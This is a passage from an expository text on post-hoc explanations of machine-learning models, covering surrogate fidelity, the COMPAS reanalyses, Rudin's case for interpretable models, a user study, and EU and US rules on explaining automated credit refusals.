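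The analyst should compare the surrogates' outputs on the same cases rather than the look of their formulas. Two long expressions that seem unrelated can give the same outputs, and the sign of one term can differ between expressions that look similar. If ten surrogates have similar fidelity but age raises the predicted risk in only six of them, the analyst cannot report a direction for age.

Stability isn't evidence of accuracy: the φ-table's misleading zero for x1 in the worked function would come out much the same in every rerun.

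The last test is to check any claim that someone will act on by querying the model. Suppose that a surrogate for a lender's boosted trees predicts a lower risk of default with each account an applicant closes. If the trees only distinguish applicants with more than five accounts from the rest, going from six accounts to five changes the prediction a lot, but going from nine to eight doesn't change it. Two queries, with and without the account, would show the effect for a particular applicant. SHAP and similar attributions can't replace these queries because, by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, they aren't guaranteed to do better than chance on such questions. Explanations of a biased model can also be made to look harmless, so an auditor should query the model actually in use.

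Yao and colleagues recommend publishing the results with the surrogate's type and settings, the data and neighbourhood it covers, how much it varies across seeds and baselines, the limits on computing time, and any known failures.

### Explainers tested on known formulas

The tests so far compare an account with a model. If researchers also know the true formula behind the data, they can check whether the model and the explanation method together give an account that matches it. Imai Aldeia and de França (2021) did this for 100 physics formulas in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*. For each formula, they generated 1,000 noise-free training cases and trained ten kinds of model, including linear regression, neural networks, boosted trees and two symbolic regression programs, ITEA and Operon. They then applied eight explanation methods and a ninth that assigned importance at random.

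They ran each method on both the trained model and the true formula, and compared the direction and size of the two results. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of attributions point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Almost every combination of model and method had a median close to 1, so even an inaccurate model could usually be used to tell which inputs raise the output and which lower it. The size of the attributions depended much more on the model. LIME's errors were similar for all models. With every other method, the symbolic regression models had the smallest errors, partly because the two programs together recovered about 42% of the formulas exactly.

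Another measure in the benchmark is infidelity. It compares the change that the attributions imply with the change in the model's output:

infidelity = average of (Σ pj × attributionj − [f(x) − f(x − p)])²

Here p is a small random change to the inputs, and lower values are better. The formula treats attributions as slopes, so a SHAP value can score poorly even if it is correct by its own definition, as it would at x1 = 1 in the worked function.

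Imai Aldeia and de França also measured how much an explanation changes between neighbouring cases. Even a perfect explanation of a curved function must change, so they also calculated this measure for the true formulas, as a reference. On this measure, integrated gradients did worse than random attributions for tree ensembles, whose outputs are steps with no useful slope.

The results were much worse on four harder problems. One was

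2 − 2.1 cos(9.8x) sin(1.3w)

with three irrelevant inputs added. Neither symbolic regression program came close to fitting this function or another with a rapidly oscillating cosine. The cosine similarity for slopes was close to 0 on both. For SHAP it ranged from 0.07 down to −0.48. Integrated gradients had the right direction in three of the four combinations, but often with enormous errors in size.

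A third problem was the sum of two fourth-power fractions that PySR had matched with hyperbolic functions. ITEA's average error on it rounded to zero, and its slopes had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the true slopes, but the similarity for SHAP values was −0.61. This reversal probably comes from errors in estimating the SHAP values rather than from the model. A SHAP value is an average of differences between expected predictions, so if two functions never differ by more than ε, their exact SHAP values differ by at most 2ε. A rerun with more samples could check whether estimation error is the cause.

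A poor score for direction or size in this benchmark doesn't show that an explanation misrepresents the model, because the model may have learned the wrong relation. An auditor should look at infidelity and similar measures, which use only the model.

### Deletion and sufficiency tests

Many explanations name only a few inputs, such as the words that led to a classification. Researchers usually test these by deletion or by sufficiency:

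deletion score = s(x) − s(x without the named inputs)

sufficiency score = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs)

Here s is the model's support for its prediction, such as the probability it gives to the chosen category. A good explanation has a high deletion score, because the prediction depends on the named inputs, and a low sufficiency score, because those inputs alone are enough to support it.

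The two scores can easily conflict. For example, a model might approve anyone who has either a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, the income alone is sufficient for approval, but deleting it doesn't change the decision. If the model instead requires both, deleting the income changes the decision, but the income alone isn't sufficient.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four on-off inputs for which three tests each favour a different explanation. With all four inputs on, the support is 20. Switching off each input on its own lowers the support by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The table shows three explanations, each naming two inputs.

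| Inputs named | Support without them | Deletion score | Support with only them | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |

Inputs 3 and 4 score best on deletion, and inputs 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency. The first explanation, inputs 1 and 2, scores worst on both, although it comes from attributions with an infidelity of zero. Those attributions are 12, 3, 2 and 1, which exactly match the effects of switching off each input alone. All the scores are correct. Input 1 has a large effect when the other three are on, but inputs 1 and 2 by themselves provide almost no support.

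The measured effect of deleting an input also depends on the value that replaces it. For the worked function at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the prediction is 5. Setting x1 to its average of 0 lowers the prediction by 8, and setting it to 1 lowers it by 6. Setting it to −2 changes nothing, because the function squares x1.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single test is correct for every use. Evaluators must decide which changes to compare, which response counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The paper advises them to state these choices and justify them by what the explanation claims and its intended use.

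Shanklin and colleagues apply this to letters that tell loan applicants why a bank refused them, using a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference case and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference case just above the approval threshold, because the letter should show where the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' example used a much stronger case, with favourable values at the 75th percentile of each input.

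The Shapley division is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor in the pair, so a letter with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

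Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would appear in the letter, although they caused the penalty.

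## Choosing between extraction and a model that is readable from the start

An analyst who wants an equation could fit one directly to the original outcomes, without training a black-box model. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is the right approach when predictions seriously affect people's lives, as in bail hearings and medicine.

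Rudin's main argument is a dilemma. If an explanation always agrees with the model, it is a readable model that makes the same predictions, so nobody needs the black box. If it sometimes disagrees, nobody can be sure that it is right about a particular case. She gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A defendant who receives its explanation can't tell whether he is among the 10% for whom it is wrong.

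The first half of the dilemma is correct for whoever controls the model. A hospital with a perfect metamodel of its boosted trees could use the metamodel instead. But an auditor examining a lender's model can't replace it, however good the surrogate is.

The second half applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, which is what Rudin means by "explanation". An explanation that describes only part of the model's behavior can be exactly right. For the worked function, "raising x2 by 1 always raises the prediction by 1" is true, though it isn't enough to calculate a prediction.

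The 90% surrogate's explanation can be wrong even where its prediction matches the model's, so querying the model and using the explanation only where the two agree doesn't solve the problem. The surrogate 2(x1² − 1) agrees with the worked function whenever x2 is 0, but even there it wrongly implies that changing x2 would have no effect. Rudin gives a more disturbing example, in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate could reproduce many of its predictions with the rule "predict arrest if the person is Black", and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

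Auditors can tolerate a surrogate that is wrong 10% of the time if they use it only to decide what to query. If the surrogate suggests that a lender's model penalises part-time workers, the auditor can resubmit 1,000 applications with only the employment status changed and count how many decisions change. The count comes from the model itself, so the surrogate's errors don't affect it, although the auditor may never test a penalty that the surrogate missed. Similarly, a scientist can test an extracted formula on new observations. Rudin's dilemma is therefore most convincing when someone uses the surrogate's reason to explain a decision to the person it affects.

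### ProPublica's regression of the COMPAS scores

COMPAS, a proprietary score of reoffending risk, is the best-known case of outsiders trying to work out what a hidden model does. Rudin points out that it is a black box only because its developer, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. Judging by its documentation, people could understand the formula if the company published it.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of them. The outcome was whether COMPAS had rated the defendant's risk as medium or high instead of low, so the regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. These are its main coefficients:

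| Input | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 |
| Black | 0.477 | 0.069 |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 0.076 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | 0.099 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.311 | 0.067 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, the constant gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the chance is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. ProPublica's widely quoted claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this ratio. But the ratio varies between defendants. If both men had five prior offences, the same coefficients would give 45% for the white man and 57% for the Black man,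 a ratio of 1.26.

The regression also includes whether the defendant later reoffended, information that didn't exist when COMPAS calculated the score, so it is a strange description of how COMPAS works. It is better suited to testing whether Black and white defendants with similar records and similar later behaviour received different scores. Such a difference could exist even if race isn't an input to COMPAS.

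### The reanalysis of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, challenged this analysis by reconstructing part of COMPAS. The developer's practitioner's guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales based on questionnaire answers. Only the two ages can lower the score, so the lowest score at any age should belong to someone whose first arrest was the current one and who has no other risk factors. If COMPAS is linear in age, these lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

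Rudin and colleagues estimated that the score for general reoffending falls more slowly with age, by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The score for violent reoffending falls by 0.205 a year up to about 22, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

Looking only at the lowest scores was a clever way to deal with missing inputs. The team had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and an ordinary regression would have attributed some of their effect to age. But only the developer could check the method's two assumptions, which are that the inputs' effects add up and that at most ages somebody in the data had the lowest-risk answer to everything.

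ProPublica's published table shows that its regression divides defendants into three age bands. It therefore doesn't assume a straight-line effect of age, which was Rudin and colleagues' reason for calling it misspecified. But their objection still partly applies because the bands are wide. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The regression treats these ages as identical, although the 27-year-old's score is about 0.34 points higher on the estimated curve. The coefficient on race probably includes some of that difference. Refitting the regression with exact ages would show how much.

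Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for the general score.

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

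Race made little difference, and the results for the violent score were similar. The researchers inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known.

That is a little too strong, because a small gain in accuracy is compatible with a sizeable coefficient. In the linear model, adding race lowered the average squared error by about 0.011. Adding a yes-or-no input lowers this error by the input's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs can't predict, and that part is at most 0.25. If race were a single yes-or-no input, its coefficient would have to be at least 0.21, as large as the effect of nearly four years of age among younger defendants. This rough calculation doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the missing answers about work and education are probably correlated with race and could account for the whole difference.

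### The developer's response

Jackson and Mendoza, two Northpointe researchers, replied that the guide's equation was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and take it as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. If they are right, they extracted a real feature of the model that its documentation had left out, which supports the use of post-hoc analysis even though they would prefer models that don't need it.

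Some of the developer's other objections had merit. The models that supposedly excluded age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reanalysis had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between the scores and criminal record, which weakens their earlier finding that COMPAS hardly depends on criminal record.

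The two sides also disagreed about how complicated COMPAS is. Rudin had calculated that if a score needs more than 130 entries and clerks get 1% of them wrong, over half of all defendants will have at least one error (73% with 130 entries). In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company, by then trading as equivant, objected that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure defendants' needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them. At the same error rate, 23% of defendants would still have at least one error with 26 entries.

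Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants don't have that access, and cited Loomis, a Wisconsin case in which the court required reports to warn that the method is proprietary but didn't require them to show how the score was calculated.

### The separate dispute over error rates

ProPublica's other main finding comes from counting scores and outcomes for 7,214 defendants, not from a regression, so a mistake about age can't affect it.

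| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a medium or high score, and reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows give error rates among people with the same outcome. The last row gives the proportion of people with a medium or high score who reoffended. ProPublica regarded the error rates as evidence of bias. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and hadn't shown COMPAS to be biased.

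Part of the disagreement is about which row a fair score should equalise. The rows are linked by

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × t

where b is the share of the group that reoffends, p is the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders who had such a score. In these data b is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if p were 63% and t were 72% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 45% and 27%. No imperfect score can equalise all three quantities when the groups reoffend at different rates.

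Rudin and colleagues made a similar point with a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Because Black defendants in the data were younger, the rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for them, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. People can see how the age rule works, even if they disagree about whether it is fair.

The exact percentages need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

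### Equally accurate models with different inputs

Rudin and colleagues modeled COMPAS scores and, for every model that used race, found one that did almost as well without it. Many models can predict about equally well while relying on different inputs, which researchers call model multiplicity. This limits what an equation extracted from any one model can show about the world.

Suppose two blood tests, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95. The outcome equals the first test plus noise with a variance of 1. One model returns the first test, and another returns 0.95 times the second. Their average squared errors are 1.00 and 1.10, and a trial on 100 patients usually would not show which is better. A perfect extraction from the second model gives an equation in which the first test has a coefficient of zero. Although this equation matches the model exactly, it is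 wrong about the patients, because only the first test affects their outcome.

Training a readable model directly doesn't remove this problem, as Mullainathan and Spiess's ten lasso models of house values showed. An analyst who wants to learn about patients should therefore compare many accurate models and trust only what they have in common, or collect data in which the two tests vary separately. The range of reliance that Fisher and colleagues calculate is one way to compare the models.

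Multiplicity also gives some support to Rudin's position. If many different models reach nearly the same accuracy, it is more likely that one of them is short enough to read.

### How accurate readable models are

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. In her work on failures of New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions by more than that. Many people still assume that readability reduces accuracy, a belief Rudin illustrates with a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but it has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data.

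Her main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

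share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS rules out large groups of lists by proving that they can't contain the best one. The search took under a minute on these data. Rudin and colleagues recommend only that people be able to criticise whatever courts use, not that courts use this list.

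Another of Rudin's examples is closer to a regression table. It has five yes-or-no inputs, each worth 1 or −1 points, and the total gives the risk of arrest within three years of release:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1 − points))

Someone aged 20 with no prior arrests has 1 point and a risk of 50%. The same person would have 0 points and a risk of 27% at 30, and −1 points and a risk of 12% at 42. The coefficients are whole numbers because a program searched for the best whole-number model. Rudin warns that rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression tends to produce a less accurate model.

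These examples come from one field. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box* (2024) makes a much broader comparison, across 110 public datasets. The readable method was a version of the lasso that can include squares of inputs and products of pairs. It penalises those terms more heavily than single inputs, because there are so many that some will seem useful by chance. The readable models usually predicted about as well as random forests, support vector machines, boosted trees and neural networks, and sometimes better. The paper also cites an earlier review of 71 biomedical studies in which logistic regression did as well, on average, as black-box methods.

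The benchmark was limited to datasets with fewer than 10,000 cases and at most 50 inputs, and it used popular software with very little tuning. Flexible methods usually gain more from tuning, so this may have favoured the lasso. Black-box methods have also improved since then. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, took a few seconds to beat a combination of strong methods tuned for four hours on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Matching an ordinary random forest is therefore no longer enough to show that a readable model loses no accuracy.

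In the breast-cancer example, XGBoost was clearly more accurate than PREDICT, the existing risk equation. But PREDICT is only one readable model, so the gap doesn't show how well the best one for those patients would have done.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Text is much harder, because no single word or smaller fragment has a fixed effect on the output. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that was designed to be readable.

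The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. They then added a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from a remainder that those concepts don't cover. A user can see which concepts contributed most and increase or decrease a concept's contribution without retraining the model.

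Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments by Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss didn't grow with more computing power. Their measures of interpretability improved with scale.

All of these figures come from the developer, and nobody has yet shown that the pattern holds for models as large as the leading commercial ones. The sum is exact only for the last step. A large transformer still calculates how active each concept is, in a way people can't read. Users therefore have to trust that a concept's score measures what its name suggests, but the scores often didn't in the concept models that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

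### Direct training, distillation or an attached account

Someone who already has a black-box model can also distil it by training a readable model on its outputs and then using the readable model to make decisions. The readable model is fitted in the same way as any surrogate, but once it replaces the black box, only its accuracy on real outcomes matters, not its fidelity to the black box.

| Option | When to prefer it | Main drawback |
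|---|---|---|
| Train a readable model on the outcomes | The data are a table with meaningful inputs | Finding a model that is both short and accurate can take skill and computing time |
| Distil the black box and use the result | Outcomes are scarce or noisy, and the black box predicts well | The readable model copies the black box's mistakes |
| Keep the black box and attach an account | No readable model is accurate enough, or the model belongs to someone else | The account may be wrong about a particular case |

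Abroshan and colleagues fit their equations to a trained model, although they could have used the original data. They have to do this if the aim is to explain that model, because an equation fitted to the data could use different inputs. Distillation needs another justification, and the best one is that a model's outputs contain less noise than the recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of a certain type of patient die. Each outcome is only a yes or a no, so an analyst would need about 340 such patients to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points, whereas a single query returns the model's estimate. The analyst can also query types of patient that are rare in the records.

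But the extra queries add no information about patients. If the black box has learned that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, the distilled equation will contain the same error. Doctors could at least see the asthma term and remove it, which they couldn't do with the original. A compromise is to take only the equation's form from the black box and refit its constants to real outcomes, as Cranmer and colleagues did with their dark-matter formula.

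To test whether the black box helped, an analyst can fit the same kind of readable model twice, once to the outcomes and once to the black box's outputs, and compare how well the two predict outcomes in held-out data. If the model fitted directly to the outcomes does as well as the other, training a black box and extracting a model from it was unnecessary.

Rudin proposed making such comparisons compulsory. Under her stricter rule, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. Under the milder one, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule would have answered the question about the breast-cancer model, because the hospital would know how many correct predictions it was giving up for an equation its doctors can check.

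## Judging whether the account serves the person who needs it

An equation that doctors can check protects patients only if the doctors notice when it is wrong. An account that matches the model perfectly can still fail its readers because they don't use it as the analyst expected or because they needed a different kind of account.

### Whether people catch the mistakes of a model they can see

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The researchers kept the model's predictions the same and varied how much of the model participants could see.

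The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw the coefficients, one for a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and the other for a model with eight. Two more groups used the same models as black boxes, and the fifth had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. After practising on ten apartments, the groups with a model did the following for twelve new ones:

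1. Guess what the model would predict.
2. See its actual prediction.
3. Estimate what the apartment really sold for.

The first step measures simulatability in Lipton's sense. The gap between people's last estimate and the model's prediction shows how closely they followed the model.

The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch a model's mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the team had invented, had three. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US prices. The table gives each difference in standard errors, where anything below about 2 could easily be chance.

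| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: two visible coefficients against the other displays | Better, by 12.1 | Better, by 10.4 |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible coefficients against the eight-input black box | No clear difference (0.7) | No clear difference (0.5) |
| Correcting the prediction for three bathrooms: visible coefficients against black boxes | Worse, by 3.0 | Worse, by 4.2 |

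People who saw a short table of coefficients were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model, and seeing the coefficients didn't bring them closer to doing so. On the strangest apartment, where they should have departed from the model, participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to it than those who didn't.

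This is surprising because people could have worked out from the coefficients that the model was adding $700,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment for its two extra bathrooms, at $350,000 each. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout, and their last two experiments support this explanation.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw coefficients corrected the mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice. The fourth experiment provides stronger evidence. The disadvantage of visible coefficients almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual.

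Length also mattered. In the first two experiments, the group that saw eight coefficients was the worst of the four at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate price estimates. The team hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times. Even eight coefficients may be too many for an occasional reader.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake. A cancer specialist would probably notice an unusual patient more readily than these participants noticed an unusual apartment. Every visible model was a plain linear regression, so the experiments don't show how well people use SHAP plots, importance rankings or curved equations.

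An organisation that plans to give its staff an equation can copy the design by giving every group the same cases and predictions, changing only the display, and including a few cases that the model is known to get wrong. It should measure people's decisions rather than their confidence, because in the first experiment people reported slightly more confidence in the two-coefficient model than in the eight-input black box (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) but followed it no more closely. The organisation could also attach an automatic warning to any case that differs greatly from the training data, since a similar note helped in the fourth experiment.

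### An explicit model for cancer doctors

Rules about explanations are written for different readers, so their requirements differ. In 2016 the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which publishes the staging system US doctors use for tumours, issued criteria for the prognostic models it would endorse. One criterion requires the model to be stated explicitly.

A complete formula suits a doctor who has to calculate a patient's risk, or a researcher at another hospital who wants to compare the predictions with what happened to local patients. Neither can calculate a risk from a ranking of features or from a list of coefficients without the intercept.

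An extracted equation, such as Alaa and van der Schaar's breast-cancer metamodel, can meet the criterion without being easy to understand. A doctor can enter five numbers into a calculator even if they can't follow the formula behind it.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European data-protection law gives a person affected by a fully automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

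The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the agency provided nothing more, and the case returned to court over how to enforce the ruling.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a demanding minimum for what the agency would have to disclose: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

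The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

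Because the judgment uses the word "could", this kind of statement is one acceptable form of explanation but isn't compulsory. The judgment also doesn't rule out short formulas, since it rejects complex ones that the reader can't follow.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates because an explanation taken from one may describe a procedure that the company didn't apply to this customer. A statement of how different data would change the result avoids this problem if the company resubmits the customer's file to the real model with one entry changed and reports the result.

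CK couldn't verify such a statement herself, and the agency argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. They also ruled that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. One decision may therefore need two accounts, a short statement for the customer and the formula for an official who can check the statement.

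### Specific reasons in US credit law

US law requires less information about the model, but it covers refusals by human loan officers as well as by software. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision (US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A lender that refuses must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough.

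*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, says that a lender using a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

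In the terms of post-hoc methods, this is the top of an importance ranking for one decision, without the sign or size of each feature's effect. This rule does not entitle an applicant to anything like a coefficient.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. In the second, published in the Federal Register (2024), it warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason from a sample form when it didn't reflect the real one.

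The regulator's interpretation has been withdrawn, but the duty still applies because it is in the regulation itself, with no exception for complex models. A final rule of April 22, 2026 amended Regulation B, but the changes summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern indirect discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes, not refusal notices.

Banks still treat the duty as binding. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) considers a mortgage applicant with enough income but no proof of legal residency or permission to work. The bank refused the application because it couldn't determine whether the income would continue. The column advises that "insufficient income" would be inaccurate, and that the notice should refer to the continuation or stability of income. A lender that uses a black-box model needs to make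 equally fine distinctions, and a surrogate that merges two related inputs could easily give the wrong reason.

### One refusal written four ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 600:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 5 × (accounts − 4)² − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and "accounts" is the number of open credit accounts. Applicants lose points for having many more or fewer than four accounts. An applicant with an income of $42,000, eight accounts and one missed payment scores 600 + 84 − 80 − 40 = 564, and the lender refuses the loan.

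| Account | What the applicant receives | Rule it suits | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The main reasons were your number of open accounts and your missed payments. | US credit law | Someone checking whether the lender considered the right facts |
| Coefficient | From eight accounts, one more would lower your score by 45 points. One more missed payment would lower it by 40. | More than US law requires, but probably too little for EU law | An analyst comparing the effects of small changes |
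| Equation | The formula above, with the pass mark of 600 | The cancer committee's criterion, if this were a prognostic model | An auditor or a court's expert |
| Change in the result | With six accounts instead of eight, or without the missed payment, we would have approved you. | EU law, on the Court's suggestion | The applicant |

The ranking has no direction, and it depends on the comparison behind it. The US commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points for each factor either with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. With some invented averages, the two methods give different results:

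| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, narrow passes | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 | 80 | +4 | 130 | −46 |
| Open accounts | −80 | −45 | −35 | −40 | −40 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −30 | −10 | −20 | −20 |

Income isn't a reason under the first method but is the main one under the second. Both lists comply with the commentary, but only the first uses the kind of reference case that Shanklin and colleagues favour.

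The coefficient adds a direction, but closing one account would raise the score by only 35 points, to 599, and the lender would still refuse. The coefficient suggests a rise of 45 points, to 609. That figure is correct for a step from eight accounts to nine, but the penalty is curved, so a step from eight to seven has a smaller effect. A single coefficient for all applicants could even be zero, like that of x1 in the φ-table, if their numbers of accounts were spread evenly on both sides of four.

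A reader can work out everything in the other three explanations from the equation, except the averages behind the ranking. An auditor can use it to check every decision the lender made and see that the penalty also applies to people with few accounts. The equation is short enough that some applicants could use it too. For a real lender's boosted trees, the auditor would first have to extract a formula and test it.

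The last explanation is the easiest to act on, and the lender can produce it by querying the model directly. For this applicant, the queries would show that having six accounts is enough but having seven is not, that removing the missed payment raises the score to 604, and that an income of $60,000 would bring it just to 600.

There are usually many such changes, so the lender has to choose which to report. Closing one account and earning $500 more would also have been enough. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to try, so a full list would be too long to read. Changes the applicant could make, or facts they could dispute, are the most useful. The US notice must still name the principal reasons, so a lender subject to both kinds of law might put the ranking and the statement in the same letter.

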